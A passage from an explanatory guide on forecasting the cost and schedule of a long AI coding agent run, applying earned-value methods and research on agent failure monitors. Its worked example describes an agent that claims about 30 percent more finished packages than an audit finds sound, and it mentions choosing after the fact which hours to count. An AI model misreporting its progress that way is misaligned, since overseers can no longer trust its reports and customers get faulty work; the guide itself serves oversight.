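|---|---|---|
| Wall time | All the time since the run started | Whether the agent was working, waiting or switched off |
| Active time | Time the agent spent working | Delays caused by approvals, outages and queues |
| Tokens | Text the model processed and produced | All waiting, and how fast the model responds |

Suppose the billing plan assumes that the agent works around the clock, so its five days are 120 hours. On day 7, the agent's claimed work is worth 4.75 planned days, or 114 hours. In wall time, 168 hours have passed, so SPI(t) is 114/168, or 0.68. If the agent spent 28 of those hours waiting for access to the customer database, its active time is 140 hours and SPI(t) is 0.81. The wait explains part of the delay, but the agent has also worked more slowly than planned.

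The harness needs a clear definition of active time. An agent that checks every minute for a reply is using the model but getting nothing done, and the overseer may want to count that as waiting. With several agents, the overseer also has to choose whether to add up their active time or measure elapsed time. Four agents working in parallel for six hours use 24 agent-hours, but the customer waits only six hours.

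Tokens are a poor measure of lateness. If the plan gives each package a token budget in proportion to its dollar budget, and every token costs the same, SPI(t) measured in tokens equals CPI and adds no information about the schedule. A run that sat idle for a week would use no tokens, so the measure would not show the delay.

The overseer should measure lateness in wall time, because the company needs its billing software by a certain date, whatever caused the delay. Active time is better for comparing the agent's pace with that of earlier runs. The company should decide which clock to use before the run starts, since an agent or its operator could otherwise make a late job look on time by choosing afterward which hours to count.

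The critical path should also be calculated in wall time, especially when people are involved. Qualls and Hastings note that when parts of a project follow different working calendars, the path with the most working time may not be the one that determines the finish. Suppose that at 4 p.m. on a Friday the billing agent starts 48 hours of work, and an accountant who works weekdays from 9 to 5 starts an eight-hour invoice review. The agent finishes at 4 p.m. on Sunday, but the accountant does one hour on Friday and seven on Monday, finishing at 4 p.m. on Monday. If the release needs both, the review determines the release date, and making the agent faster won't bring it forward.

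## Forecasting the final cost of a run

A late run usually costs more too, because the agent keeps running up model charges while it works. By the end of day 3, the billing company has spent $3,600 of its $5,000, and it needs to know what the whole job will cost. The usual forecast, the estimate at completion, adds the money already spent to the expected cost of the remaining work:

EAC = AC + (BAC − EV) ÷ index

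BAC − EV is the budget of the unfinished work. The index is the efficiency the forecaster expects on that work, so with an index of 0.5 the forecast cost is twice the budget. At the end of day 3, the agent has claimed $2,400 of earned value, which leaves 52 packages with a total budget of $2,600.

| Assumption about the last 52 packages | Index | Cost of the remaining work | EAC |
|---|---|---|---|
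| They cost what the plan allowed | 1.00 | $2,600 | $6,200 |
| They cost as much as the packages so far | CPI = 0.67 | $3,900 | $7,500 |
| Making up the delay costs extra as well | CPI × SPI = 0.53 | $4,875 | $8,475 |

GAO's *Project Future Performance* recommends calculating several forecasts, because research found no index that was best at every stage. It describes the CPI forecast as a best case, since CPI tends to get worse, and reports that people often call the CPI × SPI forecast a worst case. SPI is included because a late contractor has to hire more people or pay for overtime. Similarly, a company whose agent is late might run several agents at once to catch up and then pay to resolve conflicts in their work. If it accepts the delay instead, it has less reason to include SPI, which is misleading late in a job anyway.

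GAO also advises forecasting at lower levels of the work breakdown structure, so that good results in one area don't hide bad ones in another. Suppose 30 of the 48 finished billing packages are report templates that cost $40 each, and the other 18 are fee and tax modules that cost about $133 each. Together they cost the same $3,600. If the remaining packages are 10 templates and 42 modules, they will cost about $6,000, bringing the total to about $9,600. The forecast from the single CPI was only $7,500 because it was based on the assumption that the remaining packages would be the same mix as the finished ones.

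### The efficiency a promise requires

Suppose the agent reports on day 3 that it will still finish within $5,000. The overseer can calculate how efficiently it would have to work from now on, a figure known as the to-complete performance index:

required efficiency = (BAC − EV) ÷ (promised final cost − AC)

For the billing run, the efficiency needed to stay within budget is 2,600 ÷ 1,400, or 1.86. The agent's efficiency so far is 0.67, so it would have to become 2.8 times as efficient. An unrealistic promise to stay within budget is easier to spot when it is stated as a price per package. The agent's packages have cost $75 each on average, and the remaining ones would have to cost $27.

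GAO's *Analyze Performance* gives a rule of thumb that a forecast is too optimistic if the required efficiency is more than 5 percentage points above CPI. In its example, a contractor with a CPI of 0.9 would need 1.2 on the remaining work. On the billing run, any forecast below about $7,230 would be too optimistic by this rule.

A lower forecast can still be right if evidence supports it. If $900 of the $3,600 went to repairing a broken build system and that expense won't recur, CPI on the rest of the work is 0.89 and the forecast falls to $6,525. The overseer should check the spending log for the repair before accepting that figure.

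The US Navy's A-12 stealth bomber became the standard warning about optimistic forecasts. *Cost Performance Index Stability* (Christensen and Heise, 1993) reports that staying within budget would have required an efficiency of 1.22 on the remaining work, when CPI was only 0.76. Government analysts forecast costs up to $1 billion above the contractor's estimate. The Navy's inquiry criticized the program office for treating the CPI forecast as an upper limit on the final cost when it should have been a lower limit. After the Pentagon cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, it began requiring program offices to justify any forecast below the one based on CPI. An overseer could require the same justification from an agent.

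GAO made a similar comparison for the airborne laser, a modified Boeing 747 that was supposed to shoot down ballistic missiles. The contractor predicted no overrun, although the work finished so far had cost almost $300 million more than its budget. The prediction could come true only if the remaining work cost almost $300 million less than planned.

In *Uncertainties Remain Concerning the Airborne Laser's Cost and Military Utility* (2004), GAO forecast that the contract would cost $431 million to $943 million more than the contractor's estimate of about $2.1 billion. Even the lower figure is well above the overrun at the time, because an inefficient contractor will probably overspend on the remaining work too. Similarly, the billing run had an overrun of $1,200 on day 3 and a forecast overrun of $2,500 by the end.

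The laser contract had already doubled in value since 1996, and the program had revised its baseline several times. Part of the growth came from rework, because the program had assembled components before testing all their parts. GAO published its forecast while the work was under way, so the case illustrates how to question a promise but doesn't show how accurate the range was.

### The 20 percent rule

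The $7,500 forecast holds only if CPI stays near 0.67. Managers often rely on a rule that CPI changes little once a project is 20 percent complete. *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015) traced the rule to its origins and found that authors had used three different definitions of "stable".

The rule began with a 1992 study by Christensen and Payne of 26 reports from seven military aircraft contracts. They called CPI stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from then on differed by less than 0.2. By this definition, CPI was stable from 20 percent complete. A stricter test required CPI to stay within 10 percent of its value at the chosen point. All the contracts passed this test from the halfway point, but not earlier.

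Christensen and Heise applied the first definition to 155 contracts and found that 134 of them, or 86 percent, were stable from 20 percent complete onward. They pointed out that this is largely because CPI is cumulative. Suppose a job is 80 percent complete with a CPI of 0.70. If efficiency then drops to 0.50 for the rest of the work, the final CPI is still 0.65. When Christensen and Heise calculated CPI separately for each three-month period, only 10 of the 155 contracts were stable, even from the halfway point.

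Later authors turned the range of 0.2 into a stricter claim, that CPI would stay within 0.10 of its value at 20 percent complete. A CPI that falls from 0.90 to 0.75 has a range of only 0.15, so it passes the first test, but it has moved by more than 0.10 and fails the second. Christensen and Templin also wrote in *EAC Evaluation Methods* (2002) that all 155 contracts had been stable, although the original paper counted 134.

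Christensen and Templin then tested the new version on 240 contracts. The average change in CPI after 20 percent completion was 0.085 for contracts that ended before 1992 and 0.067 for those that began after 1991. For the 41 contracts that spanned the end of 1991, it was 0.117, which is above 0.10, so the rule failed. An average below 0.10 also doesn't show that the rule held for each contract. If two thirds of the contracts moved by 0.03 and the other third by 0.195, the average would be 0.085, but the rule would be wrong for a third of the contracts.

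The strongest challenge came from a 2008 study of smaller projects, *Does project performance stability exist?*, in which Henderson and Zwikael examined 45 information technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia. According to Petter and colleagues, CPI usually stabilized late, often after the projects were 80 percent complete. Henderson and Zwikael also doubted that the rule held for defense contracts, but they judged this by eye from scatterplots in an unpublished study.

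Petter and colleagues settled much of the argument by applying all three definitions to the same 209 defense contracts. The table gives their results and the final costs each definition would allow for the billing run if its CPI of 0.67 were "stable" and its budget stayed at $5,000.

| Definition of stable | Contracts stable from 20% complete | From 50% complete | Final cost allowed for the billing run |
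|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest CPI differ by no more than 0.20 | 83% | 95% | $5,770 to $10,710 |
| Final CPI within 0.10 of the current one | 56% | 76% | $6,520 to $8,820 |
| Final CPI within 10 percent of the current one | 55% | 73% | $6,820 to $8,330 |

The first definition produces the high percentages, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. On day 3, nobody knows whether 0.67 will be the highest CPI of the rest of the run, the lowest or somewhere in between, so the final CPI could be up to 0.20 away in either direction. The other two definitions give a usable range, but at 20 percent complete they held for little more than half the contracts.

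None of these studies covered work by agents. The billing run is more like Henderson and Zwikael's small projects than a missile program, so its CPI may settle late. Petter and colleagues found that CPI varied less on production contracts than on development contracts until the contracts were about 60 percent complete. A company that has migrated ten similar programs might therefore get steadier figures than one migrating its first.

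### The contracts left out

Petter and colleagues started with 822 contracts. They excluded 447 because the records didn't cover enough of the contract or fell outside the study period, and another 165 because managers had rebaselined them with a budget above the original target. Rebaselining restarts CPI, so they could not follow the index from beginning to end. Excluding the rebaselined contracts is reasonable for that purpose, but it removes many of the contracts a forecaster would worry about most, since managers usually raise a budget like this when they have no hope of meeting the old one.

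The 83 percent therefore describes only contracts that nobody rebaselined. An overseer at the 20 percent point can't know whether a run will be rebaselined, and Petter and colleagues cite earlier research that found no way to predict it. If all 165 contracts counted as unstable and the other 657 behaved like the 209 in the study, the share of stable contracts would fall from 83 to 66 percent by the first definition, and from 56 to 45 percent by the second. This calculation is pessimistic, because some of the 165 may have had a steady CPI before the change.

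The same problem would affect a company's records of agent runs. If the company keeps figures only for runs that finished on their original plan, its forecasts will look more reliable than they are.

### Why the usual range is too low

Christensen and Rees (2002), in *Is the CPI-Based EAC a Lower Bound to the Final Cost*, compared forecasts with final costs on 52 defense contracts that began after 1991. At 20 percent complete, the CPI forecast was on average 10.7 percent below the final cost. At 50 percent it was 4.7 percent below, and at 70 percent the average error was close to zero.

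Those averages support using the CPI forecast as a floor for planning, but individual contracts varied widely. The errors at 20 percent complete had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about a third of the contracts finished for less than the forecast. Christensen and Rees also excluded the 33 rebaselined contracts among the 207 in their database.

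Some of the shortfall probably came from work added after the forecast. In what appear to be the same 52 contracts, Christensen and Templin found that CPI fell by an average of only 0.013 after the 20 percent point. That drop would raise the final cost by little more than 1 percent, so growing budgets probably explain much of the rest. On the billing run, ten extra tax packages would raise the budget to $5,500 and the CPI forecast from $7,500 to $8,250, even if the agent's efficiency stayed the same.

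The CPI × SPI forecast, the supposed worst case, was also too low on average. Christensen (2004), in *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost*, tested it on 120 contracts and found that it averaged 18.1 percent below the final cost at 20 percent complete and 8.2 percent below at 50 percent. These errors are larger than those for CPI alone because the contracts were different. On any one contract with both indices below 1, the CPI × SPI forecast is always higher than the CPI forecast. If the billing company treats $7,500 to $8,475 as the full range, it could easily run out of money.

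Early forecasts aren't much more accurate on newer contracts. In *Revisiting reliability of estimates at completion for department of defense contracts*, Kim, White and colleagues (2019) started with 451 contracts. Studies in the 1990s had found that forecasts using CPI × SPI became accurate sooner than those using CPI alone, but on newer contracts the two behaved much alike. Kim and colleagues believe this is because SPI now tends to be high, close to 1, so multiplying by it changes little. They advise treating forecasts with caution until a contract is slightly past its halfway point.

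In an earlier thesis, *An Analysis of the Estimate at Complete for Department of Defense Contracts*, Kim (2018) found that forecasts were too low for most of a contract's life. Either the reported CPIs were too high, or contractors recorded much of their cost near the end. Late recording shouldn't affect an agent run, but CPI will still be too high if the agent claims credit for unfinished work.

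Forecasts become reliable even later in long projects. In *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts*, Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) studied 27 development contracts that lasted at least five years. Average forecasts did not come within 10 percent of the final cost until the work was about 70 percent complete. Indices based on earned schedule did no better, and the CPI forecast was too low on average for most of a project's life. The sample is small, but it did not exclude rebaselined contracts, so it is closer to what a forecaster faces.

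### How false credit spoils the forecast

All these forecasts depend on earned value. GAO wants analysts to check the data for odd entries before calculating any of them. On the James Webb Space Telescope, GAO found spending with no work recorded, and negative amounts of work, in 17 months of contractors' reports. The contractors' cost forecasts were also below GAO's range. On an agent run, negative earned value can be legitimate if a finished package has failed a later test.

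By the end of day 7, the billing company has spent $8,000. The agent reports 95 packages complete, but the audit suggests about 66.5 are sound.

| | Claimed | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Earned value | $4,750 | $3,325 |
| CPI | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Cost of the remaining work, using CPI | $421 | $4,030 |
| EAC using CPI | $8,421 | $12,030 |
| EAC using CPI × SPI | $8,443 | $14,060 |

The forecast total cost is 43 percent higher with verified progress than with claimed progress, but the forecast remaining cost is almost ten times as high, because false credit understates both the work left and the cost per unit of finished work. If a share *f* of the claimed credit is false, the true CPI forecast is the claimed forecast divided by 1 − *f*. With 30 percent false, this is $8,421 ÷ 0.70, or $12,030.

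The claimed figures also make the forecast look far more certain than it is. The best and worst cases are only $22 apart, because just five packages seem to be left and no index can add much to their cost. To finish for $8,421, the agent would have to complete the $1,675 of work that remains by the verified count with $421, which requires an efficiency of 4.0, compared with a verified efficiency of 0.42 so far.

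False credit can even make CPI look stable. Between days 3 and 7, the claimed CPI fell by less than 0.10, from 0.67 to 0.59, while the verified CPI fell by 0.14, from 0.56 to 0.42. The company's small check on day 3 had already put the forecast at $9,000, and the verified forecast has since risen by another third.

Recent progress suggests an even higher cost. Between days 3 and 7, the company spent $4,400 and the estimated number of sound packages rose from 40 to 66.5, adding $1,325 of earned value. Applying that efficiency of 0.30 to the remaining work gives a final cost of about $13,560. GAO reports that three-month averages predicted final costs better than longer ones, especially in the middle of a program. But the day 3 estimate came from only 12 packages, so the $13,560 forecast is very rough.

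The uncertainty in the audit affects the forecast more than the choice of index does. The audit's estimate of the share of faulty packages ranges from 12 to 54 percent, which gives CPI forecasts from about $9,570 to $18,310. The company should test the packages outside the sample before choosing between CPI and CPI × SPI.

All the verified forecasts assume that each remaining package will cost at least as much as the sound ones have so far, which is about $120 each including failed attempts. The job could cost much less if one repair fixes many faulty packages at once.

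### A range from past runs

An agent's spending varies even when it repeats the same task, and Bai and colleagues found that agents predict their own spending poorly. Some of this variation averages out over a long job. In that study, the most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the least expensive, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly a third of the average cost. If the costs of the remaining 33.5 billing packages varied by that much, independently of one another, their total would usually be within about $450 of the expected $4,030.

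That range of $11,580 to $12,480 is far too narrow, because the costs within a run are not independent. A faulty library can raise the cost of forty packages at once, and a misleading handover file can waste a day. The company therefore needs to compare whole runs, as Christensen and Rees did with contracts.

For each past run on similar work, the overseer finds the point at which verified progress was about the same as in the current run. The overseer then divides the past run's final cost by the CPI forecast made at that point to see how far off the forecast was. A ratio of 1.10 means the run cost 10 percent more than forecast.

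Suppose the company has records of ten earlier migrations. At about two thirds complete, nine of them had ratios of 0.92, 0.98, 1.03, 1.07, 1.10, 1.16, 1.24, 1.35 and 1.60. The company stopped the tenth before it finished, so it has no final cost, and the overseer ranks it above the other nine. The median of the ten is about 1.13, which raises the $12,030 forecast to about $13,600.

The lowest and highest finished ratios give a range of about $11,070 to $19,250. If the new run is the same kind as the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall into any of the 11 gaps that the ten runs create. It therefore has an 8 in 11 (73 percent) chance of finishing within the range, a 9 percent chance of costing less, and an 18 percent chance of costing more or never finishing. If the company had dropped the unfinished run from its records, the estimated chance of costing more or never finishing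 would have been only 10 percent.

The records should include every run the company stopped, restarted or replanned, with its original budget and all its spending. Failed work can account for most of the money, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests.

Ratios are more useful than dollar amounts when model prices change between runs, because a price change affects both the forecast and the final cost. A new model may make different kinds of mistakes, though, so the company should give the new model's runs more weight as they accumulate.

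A company with no past runs can start with a small trial. Such a trial made Smékal's cost predictions much more accurate, though mostly on tasks the model nearly always solved. Until the billing company has better records, it can use the audit's range of $9,570 to $18,310.

For planning, the company should treat the verified CPI forecast of $12,030 as a minimum and accept a lower figure only for a specific reason. The run could still cost less than its forecast, as two of the nine finished migrations did. The harness should save the forecast and the audit results every night, because once the agent has repaired its faulty packages, it will be hard to tell how much of the job was really complete on day 7.

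## Setting alarms and deciding whether to continue

On day 7, the billing company has a cost forecast of $8,421 based on the agent's claims and another of $12,030 based on the audit. The higher forecast is useful only if someone acts on it. The US Navy faced a similar choice with its A-12 stealth bomber, and the program office backed a low forecast.

### The forecasts the Navy passed over

By April 1990, nine months before the Pentagon cancelled the A-12 aircraft, its contractors had spent $1,950 million on work budgeted at $1,491 million. They had overspent by $459 million, yet they forecast a final overrun of only $354 million. Christensen (1999) points out in *Value Cost Management Report to Evaluate the Contractor's Estimate at Completion* that they were predicting they would recover $105 million of the overrun on the remaining work. Such recoveries are extremely rare on defense contracts,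 especially once the work is more than 20 percent complete, and the A-12 was 37 percent complete.

The contractors estimated the final cost at $4,400 million. The usual formulas gave $5,292 million using CPI and $6,612 million using CPI × SPI. A Navy cost analyst had shown the program office higher, more realistic estimates, but the program manager chose a lower estimate and reported it to senior officials as the "most likely" cost. When Defense Secretary Richard Cheney cancelled the aircraft, he complained that nobody could tell him what it would cost.

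Chester Beach, who led the Navy's inquiry, blamed an "abiding cultural problem" of suppressing bad news throughout the department. Christensen and Rees add that managers may hide a project's failure to protect it or their own reputation, and that program managers have to advocate for their programs. The data had shown the overrun, but the manager did not have to act on it.

The Pentagon later tried to create that obligation by requiring program offices to justify any forecast below the CPI-based one. The rule applies once a program is 15 percent complete, and cost analysts must also explain any low estimates they make. Christensen and Rees believe this protects analysts from pressure to agree to a low figure. They suspect it has also discouraged unrealistic estimates, but they did not test whether managers behaved differently.

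The billing company made a similar mistake. Its day 3 check forecast a cost of $9,000, 80 percent over budget, but it let the agent spend another $4,400. It could have set the harness to pause the run at that point until a named person had recorded a decision and the reasons for it. Ideally, that person's success would not depend on the run finishing.

### Whether earned value improves projects

The evidence that earned value management improves results is weak. Christensen (1998), in *The Costs and Benefits of the Earned Value Management Process*, reviewed existing studies and found none that directly compared benefits with costs. Most of the evidence for benefits came from opinion surveys. In the largest survey, more than 70 percent of 534 managers agreed that the Pentagon's criteria led to more thorough planning and helped managers control contracts.

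Estimates of the cost of earned value management ranged from under 1 percent to 5 percent of the contract. A Pentagon working group judged that two thirds to three quarters of the cost in one such estimate went to unnecessary work, such as written explanations of every variance. Christensen considered the spread of earned value to other agencies, companies and countries perhaps the most compelling evidence that it was worth the cost, although adoption shows only that people expected the method to help.

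*Completing Projects on Time and Budget* used records of real projects and found that regularly tracked ones were less likely to finish late. However, projects tracked very rarely or very often were more likely to be late than those in between. Frequent tracking may cause delays by wasting managers' time, but managers may also track a project more often because it is already in trouble. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but an experiment with agents could do so by running the same job many times and letting the overseer act on the alarms in only half the runs.

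### Choosing a measure and a threshold

An alarm should use verified progress. The billing run's claimed SPI rose from 0.80 on day 3 to 0.95 on day 7, so an alarm set to go off below 0.90 would have sounded on day 3 and stopped by day 7, even though the job was falling further behind schedule.

A fixed threshold also causes false alarms early in a run, when readings fluctuate most. *Dynamic control thresholds for consistent earned value analysis and reliable early warning* (2015) proposes thresholds that change during a project, partly to help managers recognize false warnings early on.

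Suppose the billing packages really do cost $50 on average, with individual costs varying by about a third of that. The run is healthy, but its CPI will still fluctuate.

| Packages finished | Chance that a healthy run's CPI is below 0.90 | CPI with only a 2% chance of a lower reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.87 |
| 48 | 1% | 0.91 |

The billing run's claimed CPI of 0.67 after 48 packages was far below all of these levels. In practice, the limits should be somewhat wider, because one bad library can push many packages over budget at once.

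In *Setting tolerance limits for statistical project control using earned value management*, Colin and Vanhoucke set such limits by simulation. For each of 900 invented projects, they generated 1,000 runs in which task durations varied by no more than a manager would accept. They recorded the schedule measures at 19 points in each run and used the outer edges of the results as alarm limits. They then tested the limits on runs in which some tasks varied by more than the accepted amount.

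Tighter limits caught more of the troubled runs but also flagged more healthy ones. Colin and Vanhoucke measure this tradeoff with the area under a curve of detections against false alarms, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In one scenario, a task was acceptable if it took within 20 percent of its planned time, and troubled runs usually had more than a fifth of their tasks outside that range. Limits on the measure itself scored 0.84, and limits on its change since the last reading scored 0.93. Across 16 combinations of assumptions, the average scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and neither type of limit was always better.

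These are good scores, but the simulated progress reports were always accurate. An agent that claims credit for faulty packages could stay within the limits.

### How many low readings to wait for

The overseer can reduce false alarms by waiting for several low readings in a row, as in the aircraft study. The next table assumes 20 checks, one every six hours for five days. It also assumes that each reading has a 10 percent chance of being low if the run is healthy and a 70 percent chance if it is failing.

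| Low readings required in a row | Chance of a false alarm during a healthy run | Average wait for an alarm on a failing run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 9 hours |
| 2 | 16% | 21 hours |
| 3 | 1.6% | 38 hours |

Two readings are a reasonable choice here. The calculation treats the readings as independent, which is roughly true of the number of packages verified in each six-hour period but not of a cumulative CPI, which can stay low for days after one expensive morning.

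The right alarm setting also depends on what happens after an alarm. On day 7, the company can test the 75 packages outside the audit sample for $150. If a similar check on day 3 had allowed it to avoid the next $4,400 of spending, a pause would have been worthwhile if the chance that the run was in trouble was above 3.4 percent. If the check saved only a tenth of that money, the threshold would be 34 percent. Ending the run automatically could destroy a job that was going well, so an automatic stop needs much stronger evidence than a pause.

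### Stall counters

Many agent harnesses look for stalls directly. One common method is a progress ledger, in which a model regularly records whether the work is advancing or repeating itself. The harness adds one to a stall counter each time the model records repetition or a lack of progress, and asks for a new plan when the count reaches a set limit.

Magentic-One, one of the multi-agent systems in Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs, has a ledger that can detect loops. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 41 percent of Magentic-One's 29 failed runs, compared with 25 percent for a system whose runs were much shorter. Replanning usually gave Magentic-One a new next step but left its false assumption in place, so it began repeating itself again in another way.

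Suppose the billing agent calculates late fees from the invoice date when it should use the due date. After five failed tests, the counter forces a new plan, and the agent rewrites the fee formula but keeps the wrong date. A better harness would make the agent list its assumptions and check each against the old program before trying again.

Wang and colleagues judged that a rule for stalls or stopping could have addressed the fault in 38 of the 95 failed runs, but was the most direct remedy in only 14. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed the fault in 70. These are judgments, because the study didn't test either remedy. It also included only failed runs, so it can't show how often a ledger interrupts a good one.

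### Predicting failure from a partial run

A more ambitious alarm predicts whether the run will fail. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models as monitors, using completed coding runs labeled as successes or failures. The monitor reads the agent's last three actions and their results at step 5 and every third step after that, and stops the run if the predicted risk of failure passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5 percent of the successful runs in a calibration set.

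*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller model that reads the task description and the last eight steps. It raises an alarm only after several votes for failure, and the alarm rule can require those votes to be consecutive.

| Monitor, agent and test | Failing runs stopped | Good runs stopped | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss, GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.5% per solved task |
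| StopLoss, GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Pro | 43.5% | 27.8% | 24.2% per solved task |
| StopLoss, Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | 19.8% | 8.4% | 30.6% per solved task |
| Fail-Fast, Qwen3.6-27B, strict setting | 30.5% | About 5% | 20.4% of tokens |
| Fail-Fast, Qwen3.6-27B, loose setting | 68.3% | About 25% | 49.0% of tokens |

The first two rows show the same agent, monitor and threshold on two sets of coding tasks. The monitor stopped more than a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded on SWE-bench Pro, but only 1 percent on the other set. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because successful runs were longer on SWE-bench Pro, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them. A billing run of several days would give it far more chances to stop the run by mistake.

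The monitor's savings on SWE-bench Pro also meant losing some runs that would have succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have solved their tasks. That may be acceptable to someone who wants as many solved tasks as possible per dollar. But the billing company has only one program to migrate, so savings on other jobs wouldn't make up for stopping a migration that would have succeeded.

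Liang and colleagues give a simple test of whether stopping lowers the cost per solved task. Let *g* be the share of spending that the monitor avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original spending, and *r* the share of successes it stops. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of

(1 − *g* + *m*) ÷ (1 − *r*),

so stopping pays only if *g* > *m* + *r*. Claude Opus 5, which judged Sonnet's runs on SWE-bench Verified, was the best of all the monitors at ranking runs by their risk of failure. It avoided 16.0 percent of the spending, but its checks cost 44.9 percent and it stopped 4.3 percent of the successes, so each solved task cost 35 percent more.

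Monitoring was so expensive partly because the tasks were cheap. GPT-5.6 Luna's 425 runs on SWE-bench Verified cost about 7 cents each, and having GPT-5.6 Sol check them added about 8 cents per run. On a $5,000 billing run, a few dollars of checks would hardly matter, and the main danger would be stopping good work.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can look accurate simply by recognizing which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its task's failure rate ranks a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one 90 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Among attempts at the same task, it does no better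 than chance.

The usual accuracy figures don't show this weakness, because more than 99.9 percent of the comparisons behind them are between attempts at different tasks or by different models. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. In a simulation, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when monitors scored about 0.84 to 0.93. Money spent on choosing which tasks to attempt did more good than stopping attempts already under way.

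This helps explain how a weak monitor can still save money across hundreds of tasks, since giving up on the hard ones frees money for the others. But the billing company already knows its migration is hard and needs to know whether this attempt is going wrong.

The signal can get stronger as a run goes on. With older Llama models, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after 20, but with a stronger coding model it stayed at chance. All these runs were much shorter than five days. For now, failed tests on finished packages are better evidence about the billing run than a prediction based on the agent's behavior.

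### Calibrating an alarm with few past runs

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activity, which an overseer can't see in most commercial models. With small models on crafting and shopping tasks, the method saved up to 60 percent of the generated tokens while keeping about 90 percent of the successes.

Their method deals with how mistakes add up over repeated checks. Two checks that each let 98 percent of good runs continue will together let 98 percent continue if they stop the same good runs, but only 96 percent if they stop different ones. The overseer therefore has to test the whole series of checks on complete runs.

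Ruan and colleagues also calculate how many successful runs such a test needs. If an alarm stops none of *n* successful runs, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that it spares at least 0.05^(1/*n*) of all successful runs. Showing that it spares at least 99 percent takes 299 successful runs. Even if the alarm had not gone off in any of the billing company's nine finished migrations, they could show only that it spares at least 72 percent. With so few records, the company should let an alarm pause a run but not end it.

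The agent can also give warnings. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping a run when the agent predicted that it could not finish within its budget saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An overseer shouldn't rely on an agent's confidence, but a prediction of failure is a good reason to check the run.

### Acting on a warning

Acting on an accurate warning can still lower an agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* that intervening rescues some failing runs but derails some good ones. If it rescued 20 percent of failing runs and derailed 10 percent of good ones, the success rate would rise by 5 percentage points for an agent that fails half the time, but fall by 1 point for one that fails 30 percent of the time. In their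 tests, even perfect prediction would have raised success rates by only 4 to 8 points.

The results depend on what the overseer does after stopping a run. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6 percent of tasks without intervention. At the loose alarm setting, restarting the stopped runs from scratch gave 66.8 percent and used 18 percent more tokens than running each task once. Restarting them with a fresh context and the old code changes, which the agent could use or discard, gave 71.8 percent and used 44 percent more tokens.

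Keeping the old code helped most when the alarm was wrong. Of the good runs stopped by false alarms, 27.5 percent failed when restarted from nothing, compared with 8.8 percent when the agent could reuse its earlier changes. For a billing run, this favors keeping the packages that pass their tests and discarding the conversation that produced them.

Another option is to warn the agent and let it continue. Wang, Ding and colleagues (*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, 2026) trained a model to warn an agent only when it predicted that the agent's next action would lead to trouble. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 54.6 to 78.9 percent on simulated science tasks and from 72.7 to 80.4 percent on web tasks. The warning model had trained in each environment, which would be hard to arrange for a company that migrates its billing software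 only once.

### The status report on day 7

The billing company can now put the whole run on one page.

| | Agent's claims | Audit estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Finished packages | 95 | 66 or 67 (plausibly 44 to 84) |
| Earned value | $4,750 | $3,325 |
| Actual cost | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| CPI | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| SPI | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| SPI(t) | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Forecast final cost | $8,421 | $12,030 (plausibly $9,570 to $18,310) |
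| Cost still to be spent | $421 | $4,030 (plausibly $1,570 to $10,310) |
| Forecast finish | Day 7.4 | About day 12 |

The decision should rest on the audit column, and mainly on the cost still to be spent.

The $8,000 already spent should not affect the decision, because the company can't get it back either way. Suppose the finished software is worth $10,000 to the company. The project would cost $12,030 in total, so the company would have been better off never starting it. But finishing it now would cost only another $4,030, so that may still be a good decision.

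The work done so far has some value even if the run stops. If another programmer could use the sound packages, they might be worth $2,000, and finishing would then add $8,000. Nine of the company's ten earlier migrations finished, which suggests a 90 percent chance of success. The expected gain from continuing is 0.9 × $8,000 = $7,200, so the company should be willing to spend up to that much more.

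### Continue, repair, restart or stop

| Option | Cost from now on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent finish its own list | About $421 | 100 packages marked complete, at least 28 of them probably faulty |
| Test the other 75 packages, then repair | $150 + about $4,030 | Working software, if the repairs succeed |
| Go back to the saved state from day 3 | About $5,400 | Working software, if the second attempt goes better |
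| Start again from nothing | At least $5,000 | The same |
| Stop | Nothing | Sound packages worth about $2,000 |

Letting the agent continue is the cheapest way to reach 100 percent on its own list, but the company should rule out this option because the software would send out wrong invoices.

Going back to day 3 would leave about 60 packages to do. At that point, each sound package had cost $90, which gives the $5,400. Going back would be cheaper than repairing only if the agent could finish those packages for less than about $67 each. Starting again would be cheaper than repairing only if packages cost less than about $40 each, which is below even the original plan. A restart would make more sense if a bad design decision after day 3 had damaged most of the later work.

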